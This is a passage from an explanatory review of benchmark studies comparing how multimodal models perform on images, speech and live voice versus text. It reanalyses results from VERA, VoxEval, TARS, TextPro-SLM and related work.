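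Size doesn't guarantee consistency either. On VISTA-Bench, the 241-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 lost 13.7 points, while the 8-billion-parameter version lost 9.1. MiMo-VL-7B-RL, a reasoning model, lost only 0.3.

Newer reasoning models also respond to images differently. Sun and colleagues saw two models write far shorter answers from images than from text. In Ge's study, the four general-purpose models, which all reason at length before answering, produced 1.5 to 3.5 times as many tokens when the article was an image as when it was text.

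On questions that the models got right from both the image and the text, between 74% and 86% of the extra output for the image came before they settled on a final answer. In the 10% of cases where Qwen3.8-27B's output grew most, it changed its answer an average of 5.8 times when shown the image, compared with 0.5 times when given the text.

Ge suggests that both patterns could come from the same difficulty, with a model that has no reasoning phase answering too early and one that has a reasoning phase spending more effort looking for what it needs. Skipped working is therefore a poor explanation for the drops in these newer models. Small type doesn't fully explain the longer reasoning either. When Ge enlarged the type until the images took up as much of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's input as the text versions did, the model still produced 1.55 times as many tokens from images as from text, though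 its accuracy was only 0.9 points lower.

### Chess positions, molecules and sheet music

The tests described so far show a model the same words as text and as an image. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) instead compares a diagram with the standard written notation for the same thing. A chess position appears as a picture of the board or as a line of letters and numbers, a molecule as a structural diagram or a chemical formula string, and a melody as sheet music or letter notation. A network of connected points appears as a drawing or as a table of zeros and ones. *SEAM* has 3,200 questions with four options each.

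| Accuracy (%), notation / picture | Chess | Chemistry | Music | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.0 / 74.6 | 91.0 / 75.8 | 80.6 / 34.3 | 79.1 / 68.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.6 / 71.8 | 94.5 / 85.1 | 58.1 / 34.8 | 97.4 / 39.4 |

Both models score close to chance on sheet music. GPT-5 does slightly better from a picture of a chessboard than from the notation, so pictures aren't always worse. When it received both forms of a network, it got 99.9% right, far more than with either form alone.

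Across all the questions, GPT-5 gave the same answer to both forms 62.7% of the time. Its accuracy was 80.4% from notation and 63.2% from pictures. If the two sets of answers were unrelated and its mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong options, the answers would still match 53% of the time (0.804 × 0.632 + 0.196 × 0.368/3). Some of the remaining ten points may come from questions that are easy in both forms.

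SEAM has no transcription check, so it can't separate misperception from poor reasoning as REST tries to. But Tang and colleagues found clear cases of misperception, in which models invented or misplaced connections in the network drawings, especially where two lines crossed near the edge of an image patch. Changing the resolution, removing the colour or turning the picture upside down changed accuracy by at most 3.1 points, so these errors don't seem to depend much on how the pictures look.

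Replacing individual words with pictures also lowers accuracy. In *TokenSwap* (2026), the drop generally grew as pictures replaced more of the words in a question, while blank images in the same places made almost no difference. The extra image vectors therefore can't be causing the drop. Models trained with more computing power had only a slightly smaller drop.

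## Spoken questions put to the same model, and training that narrows the gap

Live voice assistants have to answer quickly and aloud, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of spoken questions. A cleaner test gives one model the same question typed and spoken, and has it write its answer both times. Any difference between the results must then come from chance or from the input, including how the formulas are worded and how clear the recording is.

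Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on four open models from 2024 and 2025 in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*. All four scored lower on spoken questions than on written ones, but the drop varied widely by model and question set. On SpeechMMLU, a spoken version of MMLU, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni lost 3.3 points while the older Qwen2-Audio lost 43.1. On 1,000 problems from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning tasks, Qwen2.5-Omni lost 12.8 points and Qwen2-Audio only 2.2.

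Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on BBH fell from 72.7% with text to 59.9% with speech. It solved 178 problems from text but not from speech, so it must also have solved 50 from speech but not from text. In total, it solved 777 problems in at least one modality and failed 228 of those in the other, a cross-modality failure rate (CFR) of 29%.

*Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same group, broke the BBH results down by task and found that nearly all of Qwen2.5-Omni's drop came from one of the four tasks, web of lies. In a typical puzzle, Alexis is truthful, Shenna vouches for Alexis, Yolanda vouches for Shenna, and so on, and the model must decide whether the last person in the chain is truthful. Qwen2.5-Omni solved 86.8% of these puzzles from text and 52.8% from speech, while Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal fell from 91.6% to 50.8%.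 Guessing would get about half right. On the other three tasks together, Qwen2.5-Omni did slightly better from speech, and Phi-4 lost 3.9 points.

Hsu and colleagues think the models understand the recording as a whole but lose track of which person made which claim. To test this, they prompted the models to list the people, write down each claim and then work through the claims in order. This raised accuracy on the spoken puzzles to 69.2% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 75.2% for Phi-4. In one puzzle, Qwen2.5-Omni wrote "Cass" for Ka and "Ignatia" for Inga but still reached the right answer because it used the wrong names consistently.

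A simpler explanation for Phi-4 is that it skipped the reasoning when the puzzles were spoken, and the new instructions made it reason. Before those instructions, 97% of its responses to speech were under 30 characters, although it wrote out full solutions when the puzzles were typed. This explanation fits Qwen2.5-Omni less well, since telling it to think step by step raised its score by only 2.4 points.

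Hsu and colleagues also argue that misheard names can't be the cause, because replacing every name in the typed puzzles with a random string lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's score by only 3.6 points. But a random string that stays the same throughout leaves the puzzle's logic intact. If the model hears "Ka" as one name in one sentence and a different name in the next, it can't connect the two statements.

### VoxEval's mathematics questions

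*VoxEval* (Cui, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) turned MMLU into 13,938 spoken questions, including sets of elementary, high-school and college mathematics. GPT-4o first wrote out the numerals, units, operators and brackets in words. For example, 4 ÷ (2 + 8) became "four divided by the sum of two and eight", which keeps the grouping clear. A text-to-speech program then read each question and its four options aloud.

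The original test also required spoken answers, and the five models Cui and colleagues tried did poorly on it. The best, GLM-4-Voice, scored between 25.7% and 27.0% on the three mathematics sets, about the same as guessing. Adding spoken worked examples lowered its high-school score to 5.2%. These scores are too low to show whether speech made the mathematics harder, since the models might have failed in text too.

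*Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*, a 2026 paper by Cui et al., reused the mathematics questions with written answers. It compared three models with Qwen2.5-7B, the text model they are all built on. The three include TextPro-SLM, the paper's own model, and Kimi-Audio, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

| Accuracy (%) | Elementary | High school | College | Average drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
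| Qwen2.5-7B, typed | 82.1 | 81.3 | 80.4 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, spoken | 74.3 | 62.6 | 47.8 | 19.7 |
| Kimi-Audio-7B, spoken | 66.1 | 59.7 | 30.4 | 29.2 |
| TextPro-SLM-7B, spoken | 81.4 | 77.8 | 69.6 | 5.0 |

On six ordinary benchmarks, which cover science, everyday knowledge and story endings, the average drop was 3.1 points for Qwen2.5-Omni and 3.5 for Kimi-Audio. The mathematics drops are clearly larger, but these averages exaggerate the difference because both models scored higher from speech than the text baseline on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Kimi-Audio scored 14.8 points higher. Without PIQA, the average drops are 4.7 points for Qwen2.5-Omni and 7.1 for Kimi-Audio.

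The college questions count for a third of each mathematics average, but the college scores fit a set of only 46 questions, each worth 2.2 points. The set is probably that small because the researchers used only recordings shorter than 30 seconds. Without it, the average drop is 13.3 points for Qwen2.5-Omni and 18.9 for Kimi-Audio. Even so, Qwen2.5-Omni got 15 fewer college questions right than the baseline, a difference that would be significant by McNemar's test however the individual answers changed.

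These aren't quite same-model comparisons either, because the baseline is the original text model. If training on speech made Qwen2.5-Omni worse at mathematics in general, that loss would be part of the drop. *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that separate the two effects on general knowledge and science questions. The original Qwen2.5-7B averaged 77.7% on typed questions. Qwen2.5-Omni averaged 76.2% when the questions were typed and 71.3% when they were spoken. So 1.5 of the 6.4 points lost came from changes to the model and 4.9 from the switch to speech. No similar breakdown exists for the VoxEval mathematics.

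The test's 512-token limit on responses could also add to the drop, because it would hurt any model that needed more tokens to work through spoken questions. If the text model received the formulas in their written form, some of the drop comes from the difference in wording, which also lowered text models' scores in Wei and colleagues' test.

### Does longer reasoning widen the gap?

A small disadvantage can grow if it affects every step of a solution. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of getting each step right when the question is typed and a 97% chance when it is spoken. The gap in accuracy is two points on a one-step problem, but on a ten-step problem the model is right about 90% of the time from text (0.99¹⁰) and 74% from speech (0.97¹⁰).

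But the disadvantage doesn't have to recur at each step of the solution. Once a model has written down the numbers and the equation, it can work from its own text, as it would with a typed question. The main risk is then that it writes the problem down incorrectly, and the length of the remaining solution should matter much less.

VoxEval's results fit the first account, since Qwen2.5-Omni's drop grows from 7.9 points on elementary questions to 18.7 on high-school and 32.6 on college questions. But the harder questions probably also contain more notation, which is difficult to put into speech.

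Wei and colleagues' Spoken-MQA test groups problems by the kind of work they need. The table compares Llama-3.1-8B on typed problems with Ultravox, a speech model built on Llama, on spoken ones. The cascade column shows the results when the Whisper speech recogniser transcribes the recording and Llama answers the transcript.

| Accuracy (%) | Typed | Cascade | Speech, direct | Drop, typed to direct (points) |
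|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 70.7 | 67.0 | 45.4 | 25.3 |
| One-step word problems | 88.6 | 87.2 | 87.7 | 0.9 |
| Multi-step word problems | 81.6 | 77.6 | 78.5 | 3.1 |
| Competition problems | 53.2 | 36.4 | 36.6 | 16.6 |

The drop is only about two points larger on multi-step word problems than on one-step ones. It is largest on the shortest problems, arithmetic questions that average 4.5 words and require a single calculation, such as 37.67 minus 75.7. These are also the only questions that people recorded, so a human voice could be part of the difficulty, but the cascade received the same recordings and lost only 3.7 points. Large numbers don't explain the drop, because Ultravox also did worse than the cascade on numbers of up to three digits.

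Wei and colleagues suggest that speech models may get through word problems by matching familiar patterns without understanding the arithmetic. Alternatively, a story may give the model other clues to a number it has perceived poorly, while a bare sum gives it none. Either way, performance can drop sharply even when a problem doesn't require a long chain of reasoning.

*Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) found that speech models were less accurate on GSM8K problems whose solutions needed more steps. Text models also make more mistakes on longer problems, so this result alone isn't evidence that the gap between speech and text grows with the number of steps.

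The entity-binding paper comes closest to a direct test. Hsu and colleagues compared the usual prompts with prompts that spelled out steps to follow. For navigation problems the model had to track its coordinates, and for adjective order it had to list and classify the adjectives. The table shows how much lower accuracy was with speech than with text. A negative number means the model did better with speech.

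| Drop (points) | Qwen2.5-Omni, usual prompt | Qwen2.5-Omni, with steps | Phi-4, usual prompt | Phi-4, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective order | −1.2 | 20.8 | 5.2 | 22.4 |
| Navigation | −5.2 | 0.4 | −1.2 | 15.6 |
| Sports plausibility | 0.8 | 16.0 | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| Web of lies | 34.0 | 26.4 | 40.8 | 12.0 |
| All four tasks | 7.1 | 15.9 | 13.1 | 14.9 |

On three of the four tasks, step-by-step reasoning widened the gap for both models, usually because it helped more with written questions than with spoken ones. Qwen2.5-Omni's overall accuracy rose by 17.3 points on written questions and 8.5 on spoken ones. On adjective order, its accuracy on spoken questions fell from 73.2% to 62.4%. These results support the idea that errors build up over a long solution, but they could also mean that the models follow detailed instructions less well when the problem is spoken.

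Web of lies shows the opposite pattern, probably because its steps begin by copying the important facts into text. The content of a model's response may matter more than its length. When Hsu and colleagues raised the response limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens without changing the instructions, neither model gained more than 0.2 points on spoken questions, while Qwen2.5-Omni gained up to 4.1 points on text questions.

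### Cascades as a test of transcription

A cascade transcribes speech and passes the text to a language model. Voice products also convert the reply back to speech, but the tests here leave out that step. If a cascade does better than a speech model with the same backbone, the words must have been recoverable from the recording, and the backbone must be able to solve more of the problems as text.

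This doesn't prove that the speech model's own encoder recovered the words, because the cascade uses a separate recogniser. For Ultravox, the encoder and recogniser differ little, since the encoder comes from a faster version of the Whisper model in its cascade. Poor recordings or a much weaker encoder therefore can't easily explain why Ultravox scores 21.6 points below its cascade in arithmetic. On competition problems, Ultravox and its cascade score almost the same, so the difficulty there seems to come from wording and recognition, which affect both.

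Other comparisons from 2026 mostly favour the cascade, with one large exception. MMSU consists of spoken questions taken from MMLU-Pro, and OpenBookQA covers elementary science.

| Model and questions | Speech, direct (%) | Cascade (%) | Typed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, BBH | 59.9 | 67.4 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, SpeechMMLU | 70.2 | 59.2 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, MMSU and OpenBookQA | 71.3 | 75.6 | 77.7 |
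| Phi-4-Multimodal (7B), MMSU and OpenBookQA | 63.2 | 73.4 | 79.4 |

The first two rows come from Hsu and colleagues' study of four models. The last two come from Wang and colleagues, who used the original text backbones for both the cascade and the typed questions. Their Phi-4 is an unreleased model with 7 billion parameters, larger than the public version.

On BBH, the cascade recovered 7.5 of the 12.8 points that Qwen2.5-Omni lost when the questions were spoken. The speech recogniser correctly transcribed 123 of the 178 problems that the model solved in text but not in speech. Transcription errors can't explain those 123 failures unless Qwen2.5-Omni's encoder is much worse than the recogniser.

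On SpeechMMLU, the cascade scored 11 points lower than direct speech. Whisper's word error rate was only 3.28%, lower than the 4.65% on BBH, so the number of misrecognised words doesn't explain the drop well. The transcript's layout may have been the problem. The questions have lettered options, and a transcript that runs them together or drops a letter could make a question hard to answer. The TextPro-SLM paper reports that Whisper became less stable when a recording contained both a question and its options. A poor cascade result is therefore weak evidence that a direct model has a special advantage.

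*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared individual answers as well as total scores. For each of three open speech models, it built a matching cascade by pairing Whisper with the model's own backbone. On news topics, Ultravox and its cascade agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.93). When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, and in 81% of those shared errors the transcript was correct. The mistakes therefore came mostly from the backbone and would probably have occurred with text input too.

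On commonsense questions, Ultravox agreed more with a cascade built on its own language model (kappa 0.78) than with one built on a different model (0.65). Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its cascade, with kappas between 0.54 and 0.85. Billa's tasks have short answers and include no mathematics, so they don't show whether speech models and cascades also behave alike over a long calculation.

Most of these tests use clean, synthetic voices, which makes recognition easy. Billa also added the babble of other speakers at the same volume as the question. The stronger of his two general-purpose cascades lost 0.5 to 4.2 points, while the direct speech models lost 3.9 to 12.7 on sentiment and commonsense questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the best scores on those two tasks without the babble, lost 10.2 points on sentiment. Mishearing may therefore matter much more in a noisy room than in the clean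 tests.

Some of the failures also depend on incidental features of the recording. When Hsu and colleagues sped up the BBH recordings by 20%, Qwen2.5-Omni solved 61 of the 178 problems it had previously solved only from text. But its overall accuracy rose by only 2.2 points, or 22 problems, so it must have failed at least 39 that it had solved at normal speed. Many of its answers seem so borderline that a small change in the sound can flip them.

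### Giving the backbone a transcript

Training experiments can test a cause by changing one part of a model and seeing whether the gap shrinks. TextPro-SLM changes the input. Most speech models give the backbone vectors that mix the words with the sound of the voice. TextPro-SLM separates them:

1. WhisperPro, a modified version of Whisper, transcribes the recording. For each token it writes, it also keeps an internal vector from the 16th of Whisper's 32 decoder layers.
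2. During training, a second network has to rebuild the spectrogram from the tokens and these vectors. This forces the vectors to retain information about pitch, emotion and the speaker's voice.
3. The software averages the vectors into one and passes it through a projector.
4. The backbone receives this single vector followed by the transcript as ordinary text tokens.

The researchers then trained the backbone to keep its original abilities. They converted typed questions into speech, transcribed the speech with WhisperPro, and gave the transcripts to the unmodified Qwen2.5 model. They trained TextPro-SLM to reproduce that model's answers, a method called distillation.

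On high-school mathematics, TextPro-SLM came within 3.5 points of the text model, while Qwen2.5-Omni dropped 18.7 points and Kimi-Audio dropped 21.6. TextPro-SLM dropped 0.7 points on elementary questions and 10.9 on college ones. If the college set had 46 questions, the 10.9-point drop amounts to five questions and could be due to chance.

The distillation used 295 hours of audio, which the paper reports as under 300. That figure excludes almost 700 hours of training for recognising emotion, age and accent, another 1,000 for WhisperPro, and the 680,000 used to train the original Whisper. Still, the small figure means that the backbone needed little training on speech once it received the words as text.

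TextPro-SLM is close to a cascade with one extra vector, and the paper's average scores on the six ordinary benchmarks suggest that the vector helps little with ordinary questions.

| Version | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-7B, typed questions | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after distillation on text, typed questions | 85.0 |
| TextPro-SLM | 82.5 |
| Trained without the voice vector | 81.9 |
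| WhisperPro transcripts given to the original Qwen2.5-7B | 79.7 |
| TextPro-SLM without distillation | 69.9 |

The transcript contains most of the information the model needs, and distillation prevents the damage that training on emotion and accents would otherwise cause. The paper reports no cascade result for mathematics, so it doesn't show how much the transcript and the training each affect the 3.5-point gap. Still, a gap of 3.5 points is hard to reconcile with the idea that the spoken questions are too ambiguous or too poorly recorded to solve.

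The comparison with Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio does not isolate the effect of the input, because the backbones of those models also went through different and much more extensive training. They may have lost some mathematical ability during that training. A fairer experiment would give the same trained backbone either a transcript or speech vectors.

### Training the backbone to reason from speech

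Wang and colleagues trained the backbone with a method they call TARS. They froze the audio encoder and the projector, so the backbone received the same speech vectors before and after training. If those vectors lacked the information needed to answer, this training could not supply it.

TARS uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. For each training question, the model writes four responses to the typed version and four to the spoken one. A response to a typed question earns one point for the right answer and half a point for the right format. A response to a spoken question can also earn two further rewards:

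R = accuracy + 0.5 × format + representation + behaviour

The representation reward measures how similar the model's internal vectors are to those from a correct response to the typed question. The behaviour reward uses a separate model to measure how similar the two written responses are in meaning. The training compares each response only with others to questions in the same modality. Otherwise, responses to typed questions would usually score higher, and the model would learn mainly that its responses to spoken questions were bad.

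To measure success, Wang and colleagues define a modality recovery rate:

MRR = 100% × (accuracy of the speech model on spoken questions) / (accuracy of the original text model on typed questions)

After training on 203 hours of synthetic speech, Phi-4 averaged 79.8% on spoken questions from MMSU and OpenBookQA. The original text model had scored 79.4% on the typed versions, so Phi-4's MRR was 79.8/79.4, or 100.5%, up from an MRR of 79.6% before training. Qwen2.5-Omni's MRR rose from 91.8% to 98.9%.

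A model can have an MRR of 100% and still answer typed questions more accurately than spoken ones, because the text model in the denominator had none of the extra training. The trained Phi-4 scored 83.8% on typed questions, 4.0 points higher than on spoken ones. Comparing a model's own typed and spoken scores can also mislead, because the gap would look smaller if training had lowered the model's accuracy on typed questions. The MRR would be unaffected by that drop.

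### Better speech or worse text?

A method could close the gap just by making the model worse at text. Wang and colleagues tested their models on both text and speech before and after each change, so their results can rule this out. These figures are averages over MMSU and OpenBookQA. The Phi-4 figures differ slightly from the ones above because a different program extracted the answers.

| Change | Speech, before and after (%) | Text, before and after (%) | Gap, before and after (points) |
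|---|---|---|---|
| TARS, Qwen2.5-Omni | 71.3 → 76.8 | 76.2 → 78.6 | 4.9 → 1.7 |
| TARS, Phi-4 | 63.2 → 79.6 | 78.1 → 83.6 | 14.9 → 4.0 |
| Training on typed questions only, Phi-4 | 63.2 → 76.9 | 78.1 → 83.8 | 14.9 → 6.9 |
| Step-by-step prompt, no training, Phi-4 | 63.2 → 70.1 | 78.1 → 78.5 | 14.9 → 8.4 |

Every change raised accuracy on speech without lowering it on text. In the third row, Phi-4 was trained without any speech, yet its accuracy on spoken questions rose by 13.7 points, more than four-fifths of the gain from TARS. It must already have been able to extract most of what it needed from the recordings. Its word error rate when asked to transcribe stayed between 4.16% and 4.24% throughout, so better recognition can't explain the improvement.

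The step-by-step prompt removed over 40% of Phi-4's gap while hardly changing its accuracy on text, as one would expect if the model already reasoned about typed questions but often skipped the reasoning when they were spoken. The smaller public version did this on BBH. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, Phi-4 had to find the interest on a loan of $384.75 for 60 days at 6%. Before TARS, it described the calculation but chose $5.75 without doing it. Afterwards, it worked out 384.75 × 0.06 × 60/365 ≈ $3.79 and correctly chose the closest option, $3.85.

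*Unlocking Speech-Text Compositional Powers* (2026) reports a similar failure in a model called SpeechCombine, which sometimes didn't start reasoning even when its input ended with the marker that normally begins a chain of thought. The researchers think that training on speech strengthened the model's tendency to simply continue a text, and that this interfered with the reasoning behavior it got from its text backbone.

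Skipped reasoning doesn't explain the whole gap. Phi-4 was 8.4 points worse on speech than on text with the step-by-step prompt, and 6.9 points worse after training on text alone. Adding the two speech rewards reduced the gap to 4.0 points, so closing part of it seems to require training on speech itself. The extra rewards mattered much less for Qwen2.5-Omni, which scored 77.1% on speech after reinforcement learning with only the accuracy and format rewards. Adding the behaviour reward gave 77.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Adding the representation reward instead lowered the score to 76.5%, so making the internal vectors for speech more like those for text doesn't always help.

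TextPro-SLM's results are harder to judge in this way. It trails the original Qwen2.5-7B by 0.7 points on ordinary benchmarks, but distillation on text alone raised the Qwen model's score from 83.2% to 85.0%. TextPro-SLM would trail that distilled model by 2.5 points. It scored higher on speech than Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio, so it didn't narrow the gap by weakening the text baseline. For mathematics, though, the paper gives only the original text model's score, which distillation might also have changed.

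Neither of Wang and colleagues' tests has a mathematics category, but their physics questions involve some calculation. Phi-4's accuracy on the spoken physics questions rose from 61.4% with the step-by-step prompt to 73.9% after TARS.

Two other projects trained directly on spoken mathematics. Wei and colleagues trained the public Phi-4-Multimodal model on 500,000 synthetic recordings of mathematics problems, updating only the projector and some small added layers while the speech encoder and original backbone weights stayed frozen. Accuracy rose from 38.8% to 56.4% on arithmetic and from 27.2% to 52.2% on competition problems, so the original encoder had been passing on much more information than the model had used. *Mini-Omni-Reasoner* (2025) trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni on 3 million spoken problems, mixing silent reasoning tokens with the words of the reply. On Spoken-MQA,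 its arithmetic score rose from 64.9% to 77.3% and its reasoning score from 64.0% to 68.1%, while its replies shrank from 116 words to 43. Neither project's figures include the trained model's score on typed versions of the problems, so the gains could come from better use of speech, better mathematics or both.

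## Live voice assistants compared with text models

A chatbot's voice mode often runs on a different model from its text box, and users expect spoken replies within a second or two. In September 2025, Lin and colleagues at Duke University and Adobe released VERA, a test of voice assistants that covers 12 voice systems and several text models.

### Five kinds of question

VERA's 2,931 items, all reworded for speech, fall into five tracks.

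| Track | Items | Source | Task | Average spoken length (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 115 | AIME, 2020–2025 | Solve competition problems with whole-number answers from 0 to 999 | 43.8 |
| Web | 1,107 | BrowseComp | Find facts that are hard to locate online | 40.2 |
| Science | 161 | GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 40.2 |
| Context | 548 | MRCR | Reproduce a passage from a long conversation | 4.2 |
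| Factual | 1,000 | SimpleQA | Recall short facts | 7.8 |

In the Context track, the model hears only the question. It receives the conversation, which can run to 100,000 characters, as a text document.

When a system replies aloud, software transcribes the reply. GPT-4o then converts spoken mathematics into notation, so "f of sixteen equals fifty four" becomes f(16) = 54. GPT-4o grades each answer three times, and the majority verdict counts. Human graders agreed with GPT-4o on 97.8% of 1,000 sampled answers, including all 46 in mathematics, but on 84.3% of those in science.

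Lin and colleagues define the voice reasoning gap over a set of tasks T as

VRG(T) = E[P_text(t) − P_voice(t)]

where P_text(t) and P_voice(t) are the best achievable accuracies on task t in text and in voice, and E is the average over the tasks. In practice, they subtract a voice system's score from a text model's. They chose not to type the questions to the voice models, because those models are built for quick replies even when the input is text. But that is the comparison that would have isolated the effect of speech.

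### The scores

The table shows accuracy in per cent and the time until the first sound or word of the response. The average weights each track equally.

| System | Math | Web | Science | Context | Factual | Average | Delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime, voice | 6.1 | 0.8 | 13.0 | 9.3 | 27.4 | 11.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, voice | 3.5 | 1.1 | 11.2 | 18.8 | 17.0 | 10.3 | 0.9 |
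| Qwen2.5-Omni, voice | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| LiveAnswer, cascade | 59.1 | 13.0 | 31.7 | 0.2 | 31.0 | 27.0 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o, text | 10.4 | 0.8 | 21.7 | 12.2 | 37.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, text | 37.4 | 3.6 | 38.5 | 86.7 | 31.6 | 39.6 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5, text, low effort | 74.8 | 12.3 | 42.2 | 80.8 | 48.3 | 51.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5, text, high effort | 63.5 | 16.4 | 50.3 | 90.5 | 49.5 | 54.0 | 35.9 |

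GPT-5 solved 86 of the 115 AIME problems and GPT-realtime solved 7, a gap of 68.7 percentage points. Across the five tracks, the best text model averaged 54.0% and the best voice model 11.3%. No voice system that responded within 1.5 seconds averaged more than 11%.

GPT-5 scored 74.8% in mathematics at low reasoning effort, but its 54.0% average comes from high effort. At high effort, it scored higher on the other four tracks but solved 13 fewer mathematics problems, possibly because some long solutions reached a time or length limit.

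VERA is also too hard to reveal much about the weaker models. Qwen2.5-Omni solved 59.9% of the spoken BBH problems in Hsu and colleagues' test but averages 0.9% on VERA. It would probably have solved few of the AIME problems even from text.

### Speaking before the answer is ready

Lin and colleagues compare a text model to a writer revising a draft and a voice model to a live performer. A text model can try several approaches and correct itself before giving its answer. A voice model has to start speaking almost at once, and it can't take back what the user has already heard. If it starts with the wrong method, it may build the rest of its answer on the mistake. They also argue that producing speech uses computation that could have gone into solving the problem.

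Neither a text model nor a voice model can take back a token. The text model's advantage is that it can write out long working that the user doesn't have to read. A voice model could do the same silently, but the user would have to wait. This suggests that voice models do worse mainly because they have less time to work before answering. If this is right, they should improve when they get time to think.

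Having to reply in speech also can't explain all the low scores, because Qwen2-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 and Phi-4-Multimodal reply in text and all three scored zero in mathematics.

### Extra thinking time

Audio Flamingo 3, an open audio model, has a thinking mode in which it reasons before answering. Turning this on raised its delay from 2.4 to 15.1 seconds, but its average score fell from 1.7% to 1.5%. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that extra time doesn't close the gap.

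The result is weak evidence about whether extra thinking time helps. The model solved none of the AIME problems in either mode, and extra time doesn't help with problems far beyond a model's ability. Its science score rose from 3.1% to 4.4%, a gain of two questions, while its Context score fell from 3.8% to 1.8%. A fair test of thinking time needs a model that can solve a reasonable share of the questions.

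### A cascade built on GPT-5

Lin and colleagues also built a cascade called LiveAnswer, which separates the reasoning from the talking:

1. Microsoft's Azure service transcribes the question.
2. GPT-5 works on the transcript, with web search and a tool for running code, and sends out summaries of its progress.
3. Llama-3.3-70B, a faster model, turns these into a spoken commentary. It acknowledges the question immediately and fills long pauses with remarks such as "I'm still thinking about this".
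4. When GPT-5 finishes, Llama explains the answer, and Azure reads the explanation aloud.

LiveAnswer solved 68 of the AIME problems, compared with 7 for GPT-realtime, and closed 53.0 points of the 68.7-point gap between GPT-realtime and GPT-5. However, users waited an average of 10.5 seconds for the first sound, mostly because of transcription, and the reasoning and spoken reply took about another minute.

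Lin and colleagues treat the remaining 15.7 points as proof that separating thinking from speaking can't close the gap. They attribute most of the loss to Llama, which sometimes contradicted GPT-5's reasoning when restating it. That problem is specific to Llama, and a system that read out GPT-5's final answer word for word would avoid it. Errors in transcribing the question, or in transcribing the spoken reply for grading, could also account for some of the loss.

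LiveAnswer answered one of the 548 questions on the Context track correctly. The track requires the exact wording of a passage, which a narrator that paraphrases will rarely reproduce. Lin and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the result may be a "system-specific failure". On average across all five tracks, LiveAnswer is 24.7 points behind GPT-5 at low effort, but only 10.7 points behind when Context is excluded. On the Web track, it scored slightly higher than GPT-5.

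### Different systems make different errors

Lin and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the wrong answers into 16 error categories, with more than one allowed per answer. They then compared how often each system made each kind of error with the average for all systems.

GPT-realtime and the Gemini voice model were less likely than average to leave out a final answer or answer a different question. They tended to give complete, fluent answers that were wrong. LiveAnswer's errors included more unsupported facts (27 percentage points above average), off-target answers (31 points) and contradictions (22 points). Moshi, a 2024 speech-to-speech model, went off target 52 points more often than average, and Qwen2.5-Omni failed to give a final answer 36 points more often.

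Lin and colleagues link fluent wrong answers to the pressure to keep talking. But Moshi and Qwen2.5-Omni also produce speech in real time, and they fail in other ways, so that pressure alone can't determine the type of error. The weaker models may lose track of the task. LiveAnswer's mix of errors may also be due in large part to its failures on the Context track, which account for almost a quarter of its wrong answers.

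### Reasoning models and quick-answering models

GPT-4o, which answers without a long reasoning phase, scored 10.4% on the same AIME problems in text. It solved 12 problems, five more than GPT-realtime solved from speech, but that difference is too small to distinguish from chance with McNemar's test. The other 64.4 points of the 68.7-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-realtime are the difference between two text models, GPT-5 and GPT-4o. Averaged over all five tracks, GPT-5 at low effort scored 40.4 points higher than GPT-realtime, and the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4o makes up 35.2 of those points.

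GPT-4o isn't the text version of GPT-realtime, so this comparison doesn't show exactly how much speech lowers scores. It also can't show how much a strong reasoning model would lose, because a model that solves only 12 problems from text can't lose more than 12. LiveAnswer provides some evidence on that, since its GPT-5 reasoner received the problems through speech. The whole chain of transcription, narration and speech lowered the score by 15.7 points, far less than the headline gap.

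The results for Google's models fit the same explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash took 26.7 seconds to begin its text responses, presumably because it was reasoning first, and averaged 39.6%. The voice version began after 0.9 seconds and averaged 10.3%. The gap between the two Flash versions is 29.3 points, but Lin and colleagues calculate it as 39.7 because they compare the voice version with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

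GPT-realtime's clearest loss to GPT-4o is on the Factual track, where it scored 10.1 points lower. GPT-4o had access to web search and GPT-realtime didn't, which may explain some of the difference. But the questions on this track need little reasoning, so the clearest loss wouldn't be expected there if speech mainly harmed long chains of reasoning.

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), a later test from Sierra and Princeton University, separates reasoning from speech more clearly. The researchers gave 278 customer-service tasks, such as exchanging an order or changing a flight, to text models and to voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI. They then checked whether each conversation left the customer-service database in the correct state. In the clean condition, callers had American accents and no background noise. The realistic condition added noise, other accents and interruptions.

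| Tasks completed (%) | GPT-5, text | GPT-4.1, text | Best voice agent, clean | Best voice agent, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 81 | 76 | 71 | 45 |
| Airline | 83 | 53 | 48 | 40 |
| Telecom | 90 | 34 | 58 | 40 |
| Average of the three | 85 | 54 | 51 | 38 |

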